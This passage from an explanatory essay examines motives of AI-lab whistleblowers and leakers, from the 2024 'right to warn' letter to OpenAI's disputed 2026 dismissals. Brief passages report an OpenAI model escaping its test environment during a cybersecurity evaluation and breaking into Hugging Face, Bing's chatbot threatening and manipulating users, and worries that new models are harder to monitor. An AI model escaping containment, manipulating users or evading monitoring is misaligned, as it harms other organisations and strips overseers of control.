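Only the fourth principle would protect a leak. The signatories accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. Until then, staff would be free to go to the public. OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, but a company hotline would meet the signatories' condition only if it also led to regulators and an independent organisation, so in practice the fourth principle would have let staff at most labs go public at once. It also omits the third principle's exception for trade secrets, though the signatories presumably meant it to apply.

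The letter disclosed nothing confidential. Its nine references are all to public statements: three by AI companies, three by governments and three by groups of researchers or campaigners. The signatories wrote that companies hold non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but they gave no examples. They were asking for a right to disclose, which is why the letter counts as an open warning and not a leak. It is closer to the public letter against the Vietnam War that Ellsberg signed in 1969 than to the Pentagon Papers.

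Not everyone who signed had something to disclose. Nanda wrote that he had signed "NOT because I currently have anything I want to warn about". He thought that any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, had to earn the public's trust, and that protecting whistleblowers was a first step.

### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo was one of the letter's organisers and has explained his reasons more fully than the others. Before he joined OpenAI in 2022, he expected AGI in about 2050. By June 2024 he thought there was an even chance of it by 2027, and a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He gave these figures in a *New York Times* article that the *NZ Herald* reprinted.

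He put his reasons for leaving in writing before the letter existed. When he resigned in April, he emailed his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He wrote this before he had any accusation to answer or press campaign to justify. He also told the newspaper that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had claimed to agree but changed little, though the evidence for that conversation is his own account.

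The chief executive is about as direct an internal channel as an employee has. Kokotajlo could hardly have relied on the company's anonymous hotline, which AIWI dates to April 2024, the month he resigned.

He estimated that the equity he stood to lose was worth about $1.7 million, and other reports put it at nearly $2 million. He took the risk knowingly. He said OpenAI's paperwork and messages made clear that he would lose the equity within 60 days if he refused to sign, and he and his wife talked it over before he refused. He kept the equity in the end, but this does not count against him, since he could not have known that OpenAI would back down.

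In May he wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future but was "not sure what I'd want to say yet". Someone seeking revenge would probably have had a clearer idea of what to say. He was not risking his savings to publish a particular secret, and he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

What he said publicly shows little sign of a grudge. In his June statement he told former colleagues that he had "much love and respect" for them, and he applauded OpenAI for promising to change its policies. He did gain a reputation, with one LessWrong user writing that he had become "a bit of a heroic figure on Twitter", and he now runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. But he had also said that he was a bit scared of media attention, and it was probably not the reason he was willing to give up most of his family's wealth.

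The secret Kokotajlo disclosed was about conduct, and it bore directly on his complaint that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. He told *The New York Times* that in late 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI staff believed contained GPT-4, then OpenAI's unreleased flagship model. The companies' joint safety board was supposed to review new models before release. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out. His disclosure was probably a leak, because the information was not public and nothing suggests that OpenAI authorised him to share it.

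Microsoft denied the story and said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. Later accounts support Kokotajlo. A book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, describes a test of GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, which Altman did not mention to OpenAI's board. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported much the same after more than 100 interviews, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, the magazine quoted Jacob Hilton as saying that the episode "was kind of completely ignored". Hilton also signed the letter, so the accounts are not wholly independent, but Microsoft's denial now looks wrong.

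All five signs suggest that Kokotajlo acted from conscience. The evidence is weaker for Snowden, whose account of his timing does not hold up.

### William Saunders

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI and worked on its Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in February 2024 without giving a public reason. The exit agreement may explain his silence, but his reasons still went on record later than Kokotajlo's. In June he told *The New York Times* that he had not signed up for an attitude of releasing things and fixing them afterwards. In September he told a Senate subcommittee, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself.

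In his most striking disclosure, he said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He described the problem in the past tense and did not explain how anyone could have exploited it, so his account would have been of almost no use to a thief. It did give senators reason to doubt OpenAI's public assurances about security. He also told them that the Superalignment team no longer existed, and that its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

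Saunders got the kind of congressional hearing Ellsberg had hoped for, although he had already spoken to reporters. There is less evidence about whether he complained inside OpenAI before he left, or how much money he put at risk.

Saunders now works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, as does Daniel Ziegler, another signatory. The later job is weak evidence of Saunders's motive in 2024, since someone who left OpenAI over safety could be expected to look for work at a company that advertises its concern for safety. In August 2024, he and Kokotajlo publicly compared Anthropic favorably with OpenAI, which could suggest rivalry, but they also said they disagreed with some of what Anthropic wanted. Saunders probably acted from conscience too, though the case for this is weaker.

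Less is known about the rest. Ziegler, who helped to organise the letter, had left OpenAI in 2021, so a recent quarrel at work is unlikely to have moved him. Signatories who held OpenAI equity had a financial interest in the first principle, but the company had already promised not to take away vested equity. The six anonymous signatories could not have expected fame. Saunders told Business Insider, in *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024), that the four principles came out of the exit agreements and the dismissal of a colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner. The immediate cause of the letter therefore seems to have been how OpenAI treated people who spoke up, which confirmed the distrust some signatories already felt.

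### What the signatories made public

On 22 August 2024 Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to California's governor and legislative leaders in support of SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and protected employees who took serious concerns to the state's attorney general. OpenAI opposed it. The two men's *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) is much more specific than the June letter, but it links to earlier press reports for most of its facts.

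| Fact | Who stated it | Was it already public? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 went into use in India in breach of safety procedures | Kokotajlo in June; both men in August | No, before Kokotajlo's interview |
| OpenAI threatened to take departing employees' equity | Kokotajlo in June; both men in August | Yes, from Vox in May |
| Bing's chatbot threatened and tried to manipulate users | Both men in August | Yes, from press reports in 2023 |
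| OpenAI had a major security breach, and fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns | Both men in August | Yes, from press reports in June and July |
| Of about 30 staff working on AGI safety, about 16 remained | Kokotajlo in August | Individual departures were, but apparently not the total |
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Saunders in September | Apparently not |

The total for safety staff comes from Kokotajlo's interview with Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI.

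Kokotajlo's account of the India release became more definite as he retold it. In June he passed on what others had told him and what some employees believed. In August he and Saunders wrote flatly that the release was a "direct violation" of OpenAI's safety procedures. They appear to have been right, but they cited only the newspaper article for which Kokotajlo had been the source.

The table contains no technical secrets and no documents. Ellsberg, Manning and Snowden handed over documents that readers could check, whereas anyone who read about the India test or the security weaknesses had to take a former employee's word.

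Other insiders did hand documents to a regulator. On 1 July, a lawyer's letter on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to act against OpenAI's agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that they had already filed a formal complaint. They alleged that the agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman, asking whether OpenAI had changed the wording and how many employees had asked its permission to give information to federal authorities. The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint, and AIWI knows of no public outcome.

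It is unclear whether these whistleblowers had also signed the letter of 4 June. Their motive is harder to judge than Kokotajlo's, partly because they are anonymous and partly because the SEC pays rewards for useful information. Bullock and Arnold put the total paid since 2012 at more than $2.2 billion. An employee who goes to the SEC may be acting from conscience, but may also hope for a reward.

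### The case against the letter

Casey Newton warned in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. He found one specific complaint in the coverage, about the India test, which Microsoft had denied. The computer scientist Kristian Hammond was harsher in *The Open Letter*. He was baffled that the signatories had written about contracts instead of the dangers of AI, as he had expected. He thought that if they believed what they said, they should speak out now and accept the losses.

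Hammond's complaint is unfair to Kokotajlo, who had already risked most of his wealth. It has more force against the group, since Ellsberg didn't wait for the government to promise not to prosecute him. But Hammond assumes that the signatories had something dramatic to reveal, and most of them probably did not. Kantrowitz (2024), in *AI Employees Should Have a "Right To Warn" About Looming Trouble*, concluded that safety staff had left OpenAI because they were uneasy about its processes, not because of a secret breakthrough. People who distrust how a company makes decisions may have no single document that proves their point.

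Hilton defended the letter on similar grounds. OpenAI had published a careful plan for testing its models, he wrote, but outsiders could not tell whether it was following the plan, and an employee who saw it break a commitment could report this only to the company. Newton suggested that contracts might explain why the charges felt so thin. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who did not sign the letter, explained that the restriction OpenAI had dropped was the less important one, because confidentiality agreements still covered anything employees had seen inside the company.

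Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the fourth principle. He thought whistleblowers needed some protection, but that this principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that leaks from frontier labs could be dangerous even when well meant. He said lab employees had always been free to talk about the risks of AGI as long as they didn't disclose confidential information. He also argued that if colleagues came to see safety researchers as potential leakers, they would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that product teams there asked for her views on launches, even though they knew she might delay one, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

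Saunders and Ziegler answered that they wanted companies to build a reporting process that people would use, and that companies had little reason to do so unless there were consequences for failing. Mowshowitz agreed with the aim but thought the fourth principle went too far. In his view, someone who has to break confidentiality to prevent a disaster should do it and take the consequences. Achiam was right that the principle was loosely drafted, though calling it "carte blanche" leaves out the limits that the signatories put on it. In August Saunders and Kokotajlo praised SB 1047 for letting companies redact sensitive information and for protecting only disclosures to government officials. Those protections are much narrower than the fourth principle, which suggests that the two men were not set on a general licence to leak.

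Another objection concerns where the signatories got their beliefs. Some of the former OpenAI employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has become preoccupied with the danger of AI wiping out humanity. Goldman reported that well-known researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought this danger overhyped and AGI decades away. They also feared the movement's influence would lead to laws that stifled innovation, and critics cited SB 1047 as an example.

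Hilton replied that the issues were not "specific to any one flavor of risk", and the letter does mention inequality and misinformation as well as extinction. Kokotajlo thought groupthink was a problem inside the labs. He told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view at a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives, so it is no surprise that each lab concludes that humanity would be better off if that lab won the race.

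Belonging to a movement is little reason to doubt someone's sincerity. Most people get their moral convictions partly from those around them, and someone who learned to fear AI from friends may still think it wrong to keep quiet. Membership did give the signatories a possible reward, because their friends were likely to admire them for speaking out. It also makes their agreement weaker evidence of danger than thirteen independent judgements would be.

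Whether the signatories overstated the risk bears more on whether they were right to speak than on why they did. In 2024, Newton wrote that the harms of language models had so far been "funnier than they have been terrifying". Sayidali, Ganz and Koch later described, in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), how an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This is the sort of event that Kokotajlo and his colleagues wanted employees to be able to warn about beforehand, though it does not show that his estimate of 70 per cent was right.

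## Do resignation letters and disputed dismissals disclose secrets?

Many of the best-known AI insiders became known because they resigned and explained why, or because a lab dismissed them for alleged leaking, and they never handed anyone a document. Resignation letters consist mostly of opinions and publicly available facts, and only occasionally include something the company had kept private. Disputed dismissals are harder to assess because the company alleges a leak, while the researcher describes ordinary work.

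### Four resignations

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, until both resigned in May 2024. Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X on 17 May, the day Vox revealed the exit agreements. Most of what he wrote was opinion. He thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. But he also disclosed that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. In 2023, OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, so readers could suspect that the company was not keeping its promise. *Fortune* soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its share.

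Strictly speaking, Leike leaked, since nothing suggests that OpenAI had authorised him to describe how it allocated its computing power. The leak was very mild, and Altman did not treat it as one. He replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities rather than its secrecy, and he listed confidentiality, along with security and monitoring, among the subjects that deserved more of its effort.

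Suchir Balaji spent nearly four years at OpenAI and helped gather the internet text that it trained GPT-4 on. He left in August 2024 and told *The New York Times* in October that this kind of training broke copyright law. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, thought the allegation raised serious questions about OpenAI's methods and culture.

Balaji accused OpenAI of breaking the law in work he had done himself, but the main facts behind the accusation were already public. OpenAI had told a British parliamentary committee that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material, and *The New York Times* was already suing it. In an essay on his own website, Balaji went through the four factors that American courts weigh when they decide whether copying is "fair use". He cited published research on falling traffic at Stack Overflow,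 a question-and-answer site for programmers, as evidence that chatbots compete with the sites they learn from. His main contribution was a legal opinion, and he said he had known little about copyright until the lawsuits made him curious.

He might have disclosed more. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that he had documents relevant to their case. He died that month. The San Francisco medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. Even if he had produced the documents, a judge could have restricted who read them.

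Zoë Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 after two years there, on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In an essay for *The New York Times*, she argued that people had confided their medical fears and religious beliefs to the chatbot, and that advertising would give OpenAI a growing incentive to exploit what they had said. She worried that OpenAI would break its promises about advertisements, as she thought Facebook had broken its promises about privacy, though she did not think advertisements wrong in themselves. She also suggested other ways to pay for free access. OpenAI had announced the test and its rules weeks earlier, and a well-informed outsider could have written nearly all of the essay apart from her account of losing faith in the company.

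Jacob Coxon's letter on leaving Anthropic in September 2026 reached a much larger audience, drawing over 100 million views and a response in Congress. This attention does not show that Coxon leaked anything, since members of Congress can take up a warning because of who gives it, even if every fact in it is public.

A resignation can inform the public even when it reveals no secrets. Outsiders learn that someone who had worked inside the company, and was probably well paid to stay, thought badly enough of it to leave. This evidence is useful but hard to weigh, because colleagues who saw the same facts and stayed rarely explain their reasons in public.

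### Joseph Rotblat

The physicist Joseph Rotblat resembles these four more than Ellsberg does. He went to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, and he asked to leave. He told this story in his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, where he also recalled a dinner at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its main purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

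Rotblat did not reveal the project's secrets when he left. He also hid his reason for leaving from his colleagues, telling them instead, at the authorities' request, that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He therefore kept quiet about both the design of the bomb and Groves's remark, which was a secret about conduct. Leike and Hitzig were far more outspoken. After the war, Rotblat campaigned openly against nuclear weapons, and in 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

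In 1955 he did publish something governments had preferred to keep quiet. He argued that the hydrogen bomb the United States had tested at Bikini Atoll the year before was much dirtier than officials had admitted. But he worked this out from a Japanese scientist's measurements of the fallout, not from anything he had learned at Los Alamos.

Almost everyone who writes about Rotblat accepts that he left for moral reasons, but there is little evidence of this from the time. He gave his fullest account four decades later, and in 1944 he told colleagues that he was leaving because of his wife. His account is credible mostly because he then moved into medical physics and spent half a century working for disarmament.

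Leaving quietly did not protect him from suspicion. American security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. By his own account, he showed that nearly all of it was invented, but he had to admit being in touch with a friend in Santa Fe without permission. OpenAI's recent disputes with its researchers also involve small breaches of procedure, some admitted, and much graver suspicions.

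### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The first version of the story did not name them. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the early coverage, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the newspaper later cited anonymous sources who identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Those sources either leaked the names or were authorised to disclose them.

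In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Balesni also worked on the investigation and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

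OpenAI has publicly explained the dismissals only in general terms. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quoted a spokesperson on 1 October as saying that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later a spokesperson told TechCrunch that an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken but got no direct answer, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to reporters, a research leader praised the three researchers' work and denied that the company had punished them for raising concerns.

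Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three bodies that oversee OpenAI's safety work: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They said they had acted within "the working norms of the time" and believed they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that if people could lose their jobs in October for conduct that was normal in September, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. They asked the company, among other things, to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

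At the time, researchers inside and outside OpenAI disagreed about whether its newest models had become harder to monitor. *The Information* had published a story about this on 1 September, and the three denied being its source.

Each researcher also described what OpenAI had told them in person. These are their own accounts, and OpenAI has not confirmed them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
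|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | His managers knew, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

Wang's account of her case does not involve a leak. Opening an email she should not have read may have broken a rule, but it did not disclose anything to anyone. Wang says she had already asked the IT department to remove her access, and that it had not done so. If her account is complete, OpenAI dismissed her for a slip that was partly its own fault. OpenAI's mention of a pattern suggests it would dispute that her account is complete, but it has not said what else she did.

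Korbak says that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and that a security guard then walked him out of the building. His defence is strong but incomplete. A technical contact who refused to give an investigator non-public information would be useless, so OpenAI must have authorised him to share some. But permission to discuss the Hugging Face incident with METR did not entitle him to discuss everything. He and his colleagues also wrote that OpenAI's policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". That makes an honest misunderstanding more likely, but it also means he may not have had clear permission for everything he shared.

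Balesni was working on safety commitments between AI companies, and the letter says that board members and executives supported him. The researchers wrote that he checked in with his managers throughout, which would be good evidence of authorisation if the managers confirmed it. He also took care to remove sensitive details, but this is weaker evidence, because leakers do that too and he may have disagreed with OpenAI about what was sensitive.

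### The Signal chats and the demands from Congress

Later in October, reporters said that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert.

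If that suspicion is right, the case looks quite different from the "right to warn" letter, because a model design is a technical secret and none of the letter's signatories is known to have released one. METR's investigation would hardly justify giving a design to a researcher at another organisation. But the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and the reported evidence is thin. Disappearing messages show that people wanted their chats to be private, which leakers want, but so do many people with nothing to hide who work at a company that searches for leakers. Using the setting may have broken a company rule about keeping records, but it does not show what anyone wrote. It also probably deleted messages that could have cleared or implicated the researchers.

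On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that the members also raised an earlier warning. According to *The New York Times*, two OpenAI employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives' answer was that slower testing would delay the models' release. OpenAI did not mention this when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

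That omission is a fair reason to doubt that OpenAI volunteers awkward facts, but it does not show that the company lied about the three researchers. Casar and his colleagues called them "apparent whistleblowers", an odd description of people who say they disclosed nothing without permission. Ellsberg admitted copying the Pentagon Papers and argued that he was right to do it, whereas Korbak, Balesni and Wang deny leaking and so have not asked anyone to excuse a leak on grounds of conscience.

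The suspicion of retaliation rests mainly on timing. CNBC reported that all three had posted on X in September to urge labs to slow down or to highlight safety concerns. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which a petition for slower development then made popular. But according to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed that petition, so signing it cannot have been enough to get someone dismissed. The three worked unusually closely with outsiders, which fits both OpenAI's explanation that they mishandled information and Balesni's belief that the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

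Advocates for whistleblowers have been less cautious. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI's president signed a White House accord only two days before the dismissals, committing the company to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The commentary accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for doing so. The contrast is embarrassing for OpenAI, but a company can welcome auditors and still have rules about who sends them what. To make their case, the advocates would need to show that the researchers followed those rules, or that OpenAI had no clear ones.

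Neither side has provided enough evidence to settle the dispute. OpenAI has not identified the information, the recipient or the policy. It may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding some of these details, but it could name the policy without exposing anything. The researchers have described approvals and precautions that outsiders cannot check. Bot Mutiny found no report of an outside review of either account by 11 October, and the congressional questions later that month were about the same missing facts.

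Even so, the dismissals may change how other staff behave. Forlini quoted the researchers' fear that OpenAI might use the case to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. If employees can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, the prudent ones will say as little as possible, which will make METR's next investigation worse. This would happen even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals, because it has not told anyone what they were.

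### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had a similar dispute two years earlier. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. In June, Aschenbrenner gave his version on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Mowshowitz cautioned that the details came only from Aschenbrenner.

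Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote a document of ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached AGI, and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said that colleagues did this all the time, and that he had checked the document for sensitive material and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was already public, because in July 2023 OpenAI had announced that the Superalignment team would try to solve its central problem within four years.

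His argument is good but not conclusive. Outsiders could have inferred the date from the research announcement by adding four years to 2023, but the same date in an internal document is more informative because it suggests that people at the company are actually planning around it. If he has described the disclosure fully, it was trivial. It didn't help anyone build a model, and it hardly exposed any wrongdoing.

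Aschenbrenner believes that the document was a pretext. He had earlier written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important technical secrets, and he had shared it with board members after a security incident. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than just warning him because of this memo. The company later said that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims. The accounts conflict, and there is no public record of the meeting. It would be strange, though, for someone who thought OpenAI guarded its technical secrets too loosely to give one away on purpose.

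Aschenbrenner's position was weaker than Korbak's in one respect, because OpenAI had asked Korbak to talk to METR, while Aschenbrenner chose his own readers and relied on custom. An unwritten custom can amount to permission if managers know about it and let it continue, but a company can easily deny it later, particularly if the employee has since annoyed its leaders.

Some disputed dismissals involve no secrets. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, who had opposed the company's plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that she doubted the safeguards for children. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Her objection was internal until reporters learned of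 it. Nobody appears to have accused her of leaking, so it would be a mistake to count her among the AI leakers, however the discrimination claim is resolved.

### Telling a leak from authorised work

The most useful evidence in these disputes would be a record of exactly what the researcher passed on. Without it, people argue about how sensitive the information was when they don't know what it was. An independent lawyer or a board committee could examine the material and report on it without publishing it. Failing that, OpenAI could at least say whether the information was technical, such as a model design, or about the company's conduct.

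An email that made Korbak the contact for METR would show that he had permission to share information about the incident. That permission would not cover describing an unreleased model unless METR needed the description for its investigation. Approval counts for much more if a manager gave it beforehand, knowing what the researcher was going to send.

Who received the information also matters. An evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement with a lab can lawfully see things that a friend at another safety organisation cannot. If Korbak told METR something its agreement covered, he was probably doing his job, but if he sent the same thing to Greenblatt, it was a leak unless OpenAI had approved that too, however trustworthy Greenblatt may be.

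A disputed dismissal has to be judged by the company's rules at the time and by what other staff did. If ten researchers routinely sent drafts to outsiders and OpenAI dismissed only the one who had complained to the board, the leak was probably not the real reason. If it dismissed all ten, or had warned them to stop, its explanation would be far more believable.

A researcher can break a security rule without leaking secrets, for example by using an unapproved app to send a file that the company had approved for disclosure. OpenAI's phrase "outside established company procedures" could describe either that kind of breach or a real leak of secrets.

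Some of these cases may be honest mistakes about permission. A researcher who wrongly believes a manager has approved a disclosure has still leaked under the broad definition. But that researcher is not acting from conscience as Ellsberg did, because Ellsberg knew he was breaking the rules and thought he should.

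## How much of the AI lab leak record is driven by conscience?

Kokotajlo, Leike and Balaji told the public who they were and why they were speaking. Many other people who have leaked information from AI companies gave neither their names nor their reasons, and some of them leaked it for money or by mistake. Conscience plausibly explains a good part of the record, but the evidence for it is much weaker than in the three named cases.

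### Safety concerns passed to reporters

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety evaluations. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a catalogue of such stories, attributes the report to eight people familiar with the testing, one of whom had tested the o3 model. Testers said that some dangerous capabilities had previously come to light only two months into a six-month evaluation. They also said that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models and not the versions it released. None of this would help anyone build a model, and somebody worried about safety would want the public to know it, but a tester might also have talked out of resentment at having to rush.

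The best case for conscience among the anonymous stories is probably the one from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers spoke to Business Insider about the company's chatbot, Grok. While labelling data, they had seen users ask for child sexual abuse material, which Grok sometimes produced. One worker quit because there was so much of it. AIWI adds that xAI made no reports in 2024 to the American centre that collects reports of such material, while other companies made 67,000 reports related to AI. What these workers saw gave them an obvious moral reason to talk, and so many people are unlikely to have had the same personal grievance against a manager.

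A month earlier, an anonymous Meta employee had exposed a 200-page internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to talk to children "romantically or sensually". Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it. Nothing in the document shows why the employee exposed it.

### Product and strategy news

Other anonymous stories are closer to business gossip. Three people involved in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan to build data centres, said it had completed no deals six months after its launch at the White House. They also described disputes between OpenAI and its partner SoftBank over where to build. Investors and rivals would have liked to know this, and a source on one side might have wanted to embarrass the other. But the story also showed that a grand public promise was going badly, so the sources may also have been concerned about honesty.

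The May 2025 leaks about Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth model may have come from mixed motives. Anonymous engineers said the model was not ready, which is ordinary product news. But according to the same body of reporting, Meta had also submitted a specially tuned model, unavailable to the public, to the benchmarks that customers rely on to compare models. An engineer might have disclosed this out of honesty, then passed on news of the delay because the reporter asked.

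### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's count

*Case Studies*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), is the nearest thing to a count. It presents six named cases, plus 16 anonymous ones from March 2025 to February 2026. AIWI's researchers began with more than 70 whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies and concentrated on those about AI safety or the frontier labs. For the anonymous group, they tracked 30 selected cases and judged 16 to be about safety. They worked from public sources and asked the whistleblowers, but not the companies, for comment.

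Only one of the six named cases, the "right to warn" letter, involves staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The other five concern Frances Haugen of Facebook, Lukasz Krupski of Tesla, Shane Jones of Microsoft, and Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru of Google. Leike, Balaji and Aschenbrenner are not on the list.

The sixteen anonymous cases are a mixed group. Sorted by subject and source, they look like this:

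| Kind of story | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Staff describe harm or danger from a product | OpenAI's shorter tests; abuse material on Grok; Musk's alleged push for sexual content on Grok; Meta's rules on chatbots and children; changes to Grok's instructions that led to extremist output | 5 |
| Insiders describe how leaders treated staff, research or the board | The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team; its reluctance to publish research on job losses; its tool for finding leakers; Altman's alleged lies to its board | 4 |
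| Business and product news | Stargate's delays; Llama 4 Behemoth; the departure of half of xAI's founders | 3 |
| Sources wholly or partly outside the company | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic; xAI's Pentagon contract; the alleged use of Grok to monitor federal employees; OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profits | 4 |

Some of these placements are debatable. The people who described the departures from xAI complained about 12- to 16-hour workdays as well as safety practices. AIWI also categorizes its own cases inconsistently. It counts six at OpenAI and five at xAI, but its list contains seven and six, respectively.

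On this sorting, nine of the sixteen cases are insiders' accounts of harm or questionable conduct. Some of those insiders may not have acted from conscience, since people can expose misconduct for bad reasons. The proportion also can't be applied to all leaks, because the researchers were looking for whistleblowers and excluded stories unrelated to safety, a method that would produce a high proportion of moral concern. They also counted press stories rather than people, so the thirty workers at xAI have the same weight as the one person who revealed OpenAI's tool for finding leakers.

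AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* says that anonymous reporting is now "far outpacing" public disclosure. This may well be true, but the comparison is lopsided because it counts the thirteen signatories of the "right to warn" letter as one case and several well-known resignations as none. The article's stated purpose is to show insiders what speaking up has achieved for others. An advocacy group has good reason to collect cases that made a difference, but the record also includes leaks that nobody noticed.

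### Theft for profit or a rival

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the best-documented thief. According to the Department of Justice, between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began starting his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

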